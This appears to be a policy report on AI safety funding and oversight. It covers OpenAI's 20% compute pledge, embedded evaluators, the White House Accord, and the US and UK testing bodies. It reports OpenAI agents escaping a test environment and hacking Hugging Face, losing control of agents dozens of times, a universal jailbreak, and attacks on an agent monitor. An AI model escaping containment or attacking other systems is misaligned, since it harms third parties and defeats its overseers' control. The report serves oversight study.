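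A claimant for safety research might fare badly, as civilian claimants sometimes did. The committee that divided up metals in early 1942 gave most of the supply to immediate military demands, sometimes at the expense of equally good claims from the railways and workers' housing. Its member agencies all wanted to win the war and mostly disagreed about shares, whereas a claimant for safety research would be competing with companies that could sell the same computing power to customers. It would therefore probably need a guaranteed share or an arbiter as well placed as Byrnes.

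## AI developers' pledges of compute, access and self-policing

In July 2023 OpenAI promised safety research a share of its compute, although no government had told it to. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how people can control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, would lead the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI wrote that such systems could lead to human extinction and that it had no solution for controlling one.

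### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would dedicate the same 20% "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The amount of compute is unclear in both versions, because "secured" might cover chips on order as well as chips in use, and the announcement contains no total from which to calculate a fifth. It is also unclear whether the compute was reserved for the new team, since OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute".

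The OpenAI team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, May 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its chips came from the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more capacity between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. The team did publish an experiment in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but according to one source, the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

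All these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike supported the general complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no percentage.

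Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the work into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. By August, nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

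Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence at the company to win arguments over compute. A team with a guaranteed share should not have needed such a person, but this one competed for chips every quarter. OpenAI's leaders made the promise and then refused the requests themselves, whereas managers below Tenet had overridden his order.

OpenAI received some of the benefit immediately, because its announcement also helped it recruit machine learning researchers. Keeping the pledge would later require chips that other teams wanted ($c$). In the condition $b + pF > c$, $b$ includes only the benefit that depends on delivery. The penalty $F$ was zero, and the chance of detection $p$ was low. Outsiders learned of the refusals from people who feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares from former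 employees who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never enforced that clause and would change it.

Five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to OpenAI that summer to ask whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would uphold it (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He said the commitment covered "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" and ran over several years. Altman repeated the pledge on social media on 1 August (NDTV, 2024).

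The pledge's purpose had broadened by 2024. In 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. In 2024 Kwon wrote of AI safety in general, and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman had pledged the compute for "safety measures". Under that wording, OpenAI could count product safety work, which it had originally treated as separate, toward the pledge.

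According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### Why 20% of the compute "secured to date" shrinks

Full delivery would still have left safety research with a small part of OpenAI's compute by 2026. Let $C_0$ be the compute that OpenAI had secured in July 2023, and suppose that its total grows by a factor of $g$ every year. A fifth of $C_0$ is a fixed amount, so after $t$ years its share of the total is

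$$\frac{0.2\,C_0}{C_0\,g^t} = \frac{0.2}{g^t}.$$

If the total triples every year, the share is 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

The phrase "over the next four years" is also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the compute in the last. The table works through these readings with invented numbers, for a company that starts with 100 units of compute and triples its total every year. The percentages in brackets are shares of the company's total for the period.

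| Year starting in July | Company's total | 20% each year | 5% each year | 2% for three years, then 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 2 (2%) |
| 2024 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| 2025 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) |
| All four years | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) |

A fifth of the compute, including later growth, would have been 800 units. The pledge provides a tenth of that under the most generous reading in the table and a fortieth under each of the other two.

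Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 by July 2023 (again an invented figure), the pledge would cover 20,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 total.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise also depends on which reading is correct. If it promised 20% from the start, a team that got 1–2% in its first year received at most a tenth of what was promised. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, the same 1–2% was on schedule, and the company has until July 2027 to deliver the rest. Few readers in 2023 are likely to have understood the promise that way, but the announcement doesn't rule it out. OpenAI could have avoided the dilution, and the dispute over what it promised, by pledging a stated percentage of each quarter's compute and publishing a rule for what counts.

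### Early access for government testers

Developers have also promised access to outsiders. In August 2024 Altman said that OpenAI would give CAISI early access to its next frontier model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its voluntary agreements with the two bodies and the resulting work. In July 2025 CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. Early access had helped CAISI understand the system's design, but its team attacked the version that OpenAI had already released.

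OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, suggest that it gives outside testers fairly broad access. The company said that testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. But this is the developer's own account, and "early access" is about as vague as "compute secured to date". A developer can promise it without specifying which version testers will get, for how many days, or whether they can test the safeguards that the public will rely on.

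In April 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration to verify the fix. Although OpenAI had given UK AISI access, the public still had only the company's word that the released version was safe.

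Private evaluators worked under similar limits. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR a version without the usual guardrails and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before it came out.

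### Evaluators inside the companies

The following month OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on site for six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was too much material for three people to read in that time, so they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

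On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to host *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company had settled how many evaluators would come, how long they would stay, or who would pay them.

Anthropic acted first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction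 as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

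According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but conceded that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is probably that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

The company also said that evaluators should be independent, with no stake in the developer and no financial dependence on it. METR fits fairly well. It says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for such work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, fits less well. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. In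 an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Under the Accenture agreement, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. By the rough estimate earlier in this report, Anthropic spent about $390 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026. Even if that estimate is three times the true figure, Anthropic could meet the expectation without spending more.

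OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has the fullest arrangement, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether models have tried it, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

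The other agreements are narrower. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study one very large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform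 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restrictions on conversations look worse because OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to volunteer worries to an assessor.

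Limited access can still produce results. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a summary on METR's website. METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. Short, narrow projects can't easily check whether a company follows its own safety rules, and Zvi observed that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers this.

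### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, between the September pledges and these agreements, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the main cloud companies, therefore stayed outside the Accord.

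The Accord is one page long. Each signatory undertakes to monitor the capabilities and behaviour of its models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's final lines, according to which "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

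None of these undertakings specifies an amount, so a company could meet them with an internal team of three people or three hundred. The Accord also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each signatory chooses who examines it and can agree with them on what to examine. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty under its terms.

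Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that this group of senior officials will consult companies and others, then report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. In this report's terms, the group is a coordinating authority, and its position towards developers is similar to the position Koskinen's Year 2000 council had towards the banks.

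Like Koskinen, the officials have begun with dates. They met the six companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. These dates improve on the original text because an outsider can check, for example, whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But Koskinen could publish the percentage of systems repaired in each sector, whereas the Accord's dates only measure whether the companies have set up checks, not what they do with them.

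The Accord might ease the mutual suspicion that undermined the requisitions under the Articles of Confederation, because rivals signed it together. But it can do so only if each signatory can see that the others are complying, which may be hard when each chooses its own auditors and there is no common auditing method.

### The case for pledges

Pledges can take effect quickly. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's promise, and OpenAI's limited agreements took 65 days. A legislature probably couldn't draft, pass and bring into force a rule on access in that time.

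They are also easier to revise, which matters when nobody knows what the right terms are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. A law that prescribed today's tests could commit companies to methods that evaluators themselves distrust. Anthropic and OpenAI are in effect trying different contracts, and a regulator could later copy the one that works better.

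The strongest argument for such pledges is probably that other people can quote them. The senators could ask about the 20% figure only because OpenAI had named it. Before he left OpenAI, Balesni heard external auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already committed the company publicly.

How well this works depends on how precise the promise is and how many promises the company has made, because a company with several can choose which one to be judged by. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. The agreements may well be sufficient by that standard, but Zvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

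Public criticism can also discourage specific pledges. OpenAI attracted years of complaints because it gave a number, while critics would have had much less to measure if a company had promised only to take safety seriously. Developers may have concluded that vague promises are safer. The Accord contains no quantities, which is consistent with this, although a one-page text that six companies had to accept would probably have been vague anyway.

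### When a broken promise has legal consequences

Laws against deception can apply to a company's statements about its voluntary commitments. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that its safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit relies partly on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it had responded openly with technical reports and stronger safeguards.

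California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, though. The state's other demands could cost far more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

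If the suit succeeds, it will punish misleading statements and dangerous testing, but it won't give anyone a right to the compute or access that a developer has promised. A company can also reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less.

Bonta's office had more leverage over OpenAI when the company needed its consent. OpenAI wanted to convert its business, which a nonprofit controlled, into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions in return, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring. One requires the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI made these promises to get the officials' approval, whereas it had offered its researchers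 20% of its compute voluntarily and on its own terms.

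## Government AI safety bodies in the United States and Britain

Bonta could get promises from OpenAI because the company needed his consent, but the government bodies that specialise in AI safety have no such power over developers. CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain test the models that companies agree to show them, and neither can block a release or order a company to spend more on safety. Their influence depends on their own money and expertise, and on whether developers and more powerful officials listen to them.

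### CAISSI's origin, budget and agreements

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

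Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, while developers' spending multiplied. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances better computer systems in federal agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* therefore puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Anthropic spends that much on safety compute every week, by the rough and probably high estimate at the start of this report. The loan is a poor basis for permanent hiring, because once it runs out the centre will drop back to $10 million a year unless Congress provides more.

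The centre is small, but many people in Washington rate its technical staff highly. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts who test models could easily earn more at a company, according to FedScoop. He wanted the centre to attract them for limited "tours of duty", and agreed that this would take more money.

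Developers give the centre access under voluntary agreements. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These build on earlier partnerships, which were renegotiated to fit the administration's policies. The agreements let government staff test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

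Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security, so the centre can use expertise that it could not afford to hire. Some tests take place on classified systems. In theory the centre also coordinates federal agencies on AI risks, but no statute gives it that job, so an agency could apparently refuse to lend its experts without breaking the law.

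The centre can't oblige developers to act on its findings either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national safety standards. CAISI can run similar tests on AI models, but only if developers give it access.

### Departures and unpublished reports

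In April 2026 the centre chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to accounts that Transformer cites. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

The public could also no longer see much of the centre's work. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed the web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

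A full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, which can justify redacting a report but not withholding all of them. Publication was also the centre's best way to put pressure on a developer. Koskinen had no power over the oil industry in 1999, but he could publish how far behind it was. A centre that can't publish has to persuade the developer privately or find an official with more power who will act on its findings.

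Officials with that power have not relied much on the centre. It had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

### Bills to write CAISSI into law

Because the centre has no statute of its own, an administration can abolish it or change its duties without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre a statute. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. It would provide $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation but only a third more than the centre has in 2026 with the loan.

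Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. Accounts differ on why the bill doesn't include that sum. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Transformer's sources said a House rule limited the bill to a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Both explanations may be true. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported the larger amount.

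A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and the centre would license private auditors of AI models. A frontier developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. Most Democrats considered this override too broad, which all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. The sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

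As of July, only the committee had approved the smaller bill. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Even if it passes, it only authorises $20 million, and the centre receives nothing extra until Congress appropriates money for it.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the smaller bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". A statute would make the centre harder to close and might attract staff who want a secure job. It would not require developers to provide models or officials to read the results.

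The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some members of the committee have considered moving it to the Departments of Energy, War (the administration's name for Defense) or State. The Commerce Department, which houses NIST, exists to promote economic growth, and this can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. The Department of Energy has experience with national security and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving there could give the centre more compute of its own, which it could use without a developer's consent, but would not by itself give it access to unreleased models.

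### The voluntary testing framework of August 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It opens with a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but it also creates a new arrangement for testing the most capable models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a voluntary framework is to be designed by the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. They are also to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide whether a new system counts as a frontier model. Developers who join can ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify.

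The three agencies do not include CAISI. Transformer cites a report that the centre would play a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards, but does not explain what the centre would do. The order gives the power to classify models to an intelligence agency with far greater resources than CAISI.

Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't train a model to score just below the threshold, but outsiders also can't tell which models the framework covers or whether a developer has withheld one. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also found that many details of the process remained confidential.

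Joining is optional. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* quotes the order as saying that it does not authorise "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In terms of the condition $b + pF > c$, the NSA may be good at detecting a frontier model, but the order sets no penalty for releasing one without telling the agency. heise online doubts how free the choice is and calls the companies "voluntold". A developer that hopes to sell to the military may hesitate to refuse the NSA. That pressure is hard to observe from outside, and it would affect a company with no government customers much less.

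The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is more direct about resources that the government already controls. It gives OMB 30 days to determine whether existing federal grant programmes have money for people developing AI that detects software vulnerabilities. It also gives the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, 60 days to expand a scheme for recruiting cybersecurity specialists. Each instruction names an official, a task and a deadline. The widely quoted lines of Tenet's memorandum contained none of these. But OMB only has to find out whether money is available, so it could comply by reporting that there is none. The purpose is also narrow, because finding flaws in software protects people against AI-assisted attacks but does little to show whether an AI model is safe.

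### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it with three other officials, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other three are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

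In the post quoted by The Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*, Trump tasked the group with coordinating federal efforts so that America stays ahead in the technology and all Americans benefit. The group will also handle the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. Safety is one of several goals and may conflict with staying ahead.

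The group first met on 15 October, and Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it had formally adopted a charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises what journalists learned of the charter. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The group must examine risks to water, energy, finance, farming and transport, as well as biological threats. Its report to Trump will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation.

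Under these reported provisions, the Force is to work with agencies such as the Pentagon and the Justice Department and make recommendations. None of the provisions lets it move an agency's money, approve its budget or assign its staff. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, relaying the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, noted that the White House had released no official details of the Force's powers. The charter became known through the Wall Street Journal and Politico, which had seen a copy, so an unreported clause could change this assessment. But no clause could appropriate money, because only Congress can do that.

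Clinton's order gave Koskinen a claim on agencies' staff. The reported charter contains nothing similar, although the Force has more powerful members. Hegseth can assign Pentagon staff to a task, Kupor can help agencies to hire, and Ferguson can open an investigation. Clayton has some power over the budgets of the intelligence agencies. If the members agree, each can act through his own department, but Clayton apparently can't overrule those who disagree.

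Disagreement is likely. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the group's task as reconciling fiercely divided Cabinet factions. Unlike Byrnes in 1943, Clayton would have to take such disputes to Wiles or the president.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees that the task force set up at its first meeting. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Sacks leads a study of risks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on carrying out the White House Accord.

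Michael's committee is the most relevant to developers' behaviour because it will work on ways for them to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the charter reportedly treats a legal duty to notify the government as something for the group to consider, which suggests that the Force's leaders don't think they can already impose one. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing. Those agencies can punish a company that breaks an existing law, but warning the government late does not necessarily break one.

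According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force will look at how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. Clayton expects the rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, as models for managing risk. Both agencies talk often with the firms they supervise, but those firms know that the agencies can also legally inspect and penalise them. The Force has no such powers over AI developers.

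The White House also limited the group to 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the first meeting. Unless Trump extends its term, the group will disband soon after it makes its recommendations to agencies, and someone else will have to check whether the agencies followed them.

Agencies have meanwhile kept command of their own staff. In early November the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will work with Clayton, but the two officials who run it answer to the Attorney General. This may be a sensible way to work together, but it means Clayton needs the Attorney General's agreement to give its staff other work.

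Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. She has a stake in this criticism because her own draft bill would provide one, but she is right about money, which Congress must approve. According to Politico, the White House announced the group without first telling several influential Republican senators. Any new spending or legal duties that the report recommends will need those senators' votes.

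### CAISSI's informal line to the White House

According to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, officials at CAISSI were asked shortly before 8 November 2026 to report informally to a White House office. The article cites two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon is a technical question, and a test is worth little if readers suspect that an official has changed the results. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that such posts should go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

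Other observers think the centre could gain from direct access to the president's office, which might make its staff harder to ignore and their work seem more worth paying for. Some of the earlier cases support this. Koskinen reported to the president, and McCaffrey had a seat in the Cabinet when he challenged the Pentagon. Both got more from agencies than their formal powers would suggest.

The critics are right about the danger, but the centre already had little independence. The White House had dismissed a director in April, and the administration had stopped the reports in June. The comparison with Koskinen overstates the case for greater prominence, because a presidential order named him and agency heads knew whom he spoke for. An informal line gives CAISSI no public standing, and the White House can drop it at any time. It also brings no extra money unless the administration requests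 it and Congress agrees.

The hopeful reading will be more plausible if the centre starts publishing again and the next budget request is well above $10 million. If the reports stay secret and the budget stays flat, the centre will have gained no power by moving closer to those who hold it.

### How UK AISI gains influence

The British government set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, but it has much more money. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million a year. Transformer gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding, but counts the American loan in CAISI's total, bringing it to $15 million. That implies just under $90 million for UK AISI, close to the estimate from the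 Associated Press figures.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, but it still has up to twice as much money per employee, which leaves more for research grants, outside contractors and computing.

When the government founded the institute, it promised priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100, which is plenty for testing models and running modest experiments. But the entire machine has only about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the institute has to share it with other researchers. Like CAISI, the institute can study a frontier model only if the developer provides access.

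Developers benefit from providing access because they would much rather learn about a flaw from a government tester than from a criminal, and a team that regularly finds flaws saves them work. Good testers therefore raise the developer's own benefit from cooperating, $b$, without any threat. The institute needs money to hire such testers, and their results encourage developers to show it the next model. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

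The findings can reach officials who do have legal powers. Transformer reports that the institute feeds its work into regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and one of its interim directors used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. American testers had no such route to officials in April, when the White House dismissed their director.

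The British institute's access is also limited, and it could not properly verify OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5. OpenAI decided what the testers saw and when, as a company can under any voluntary arrangement.

### Paying for safety work

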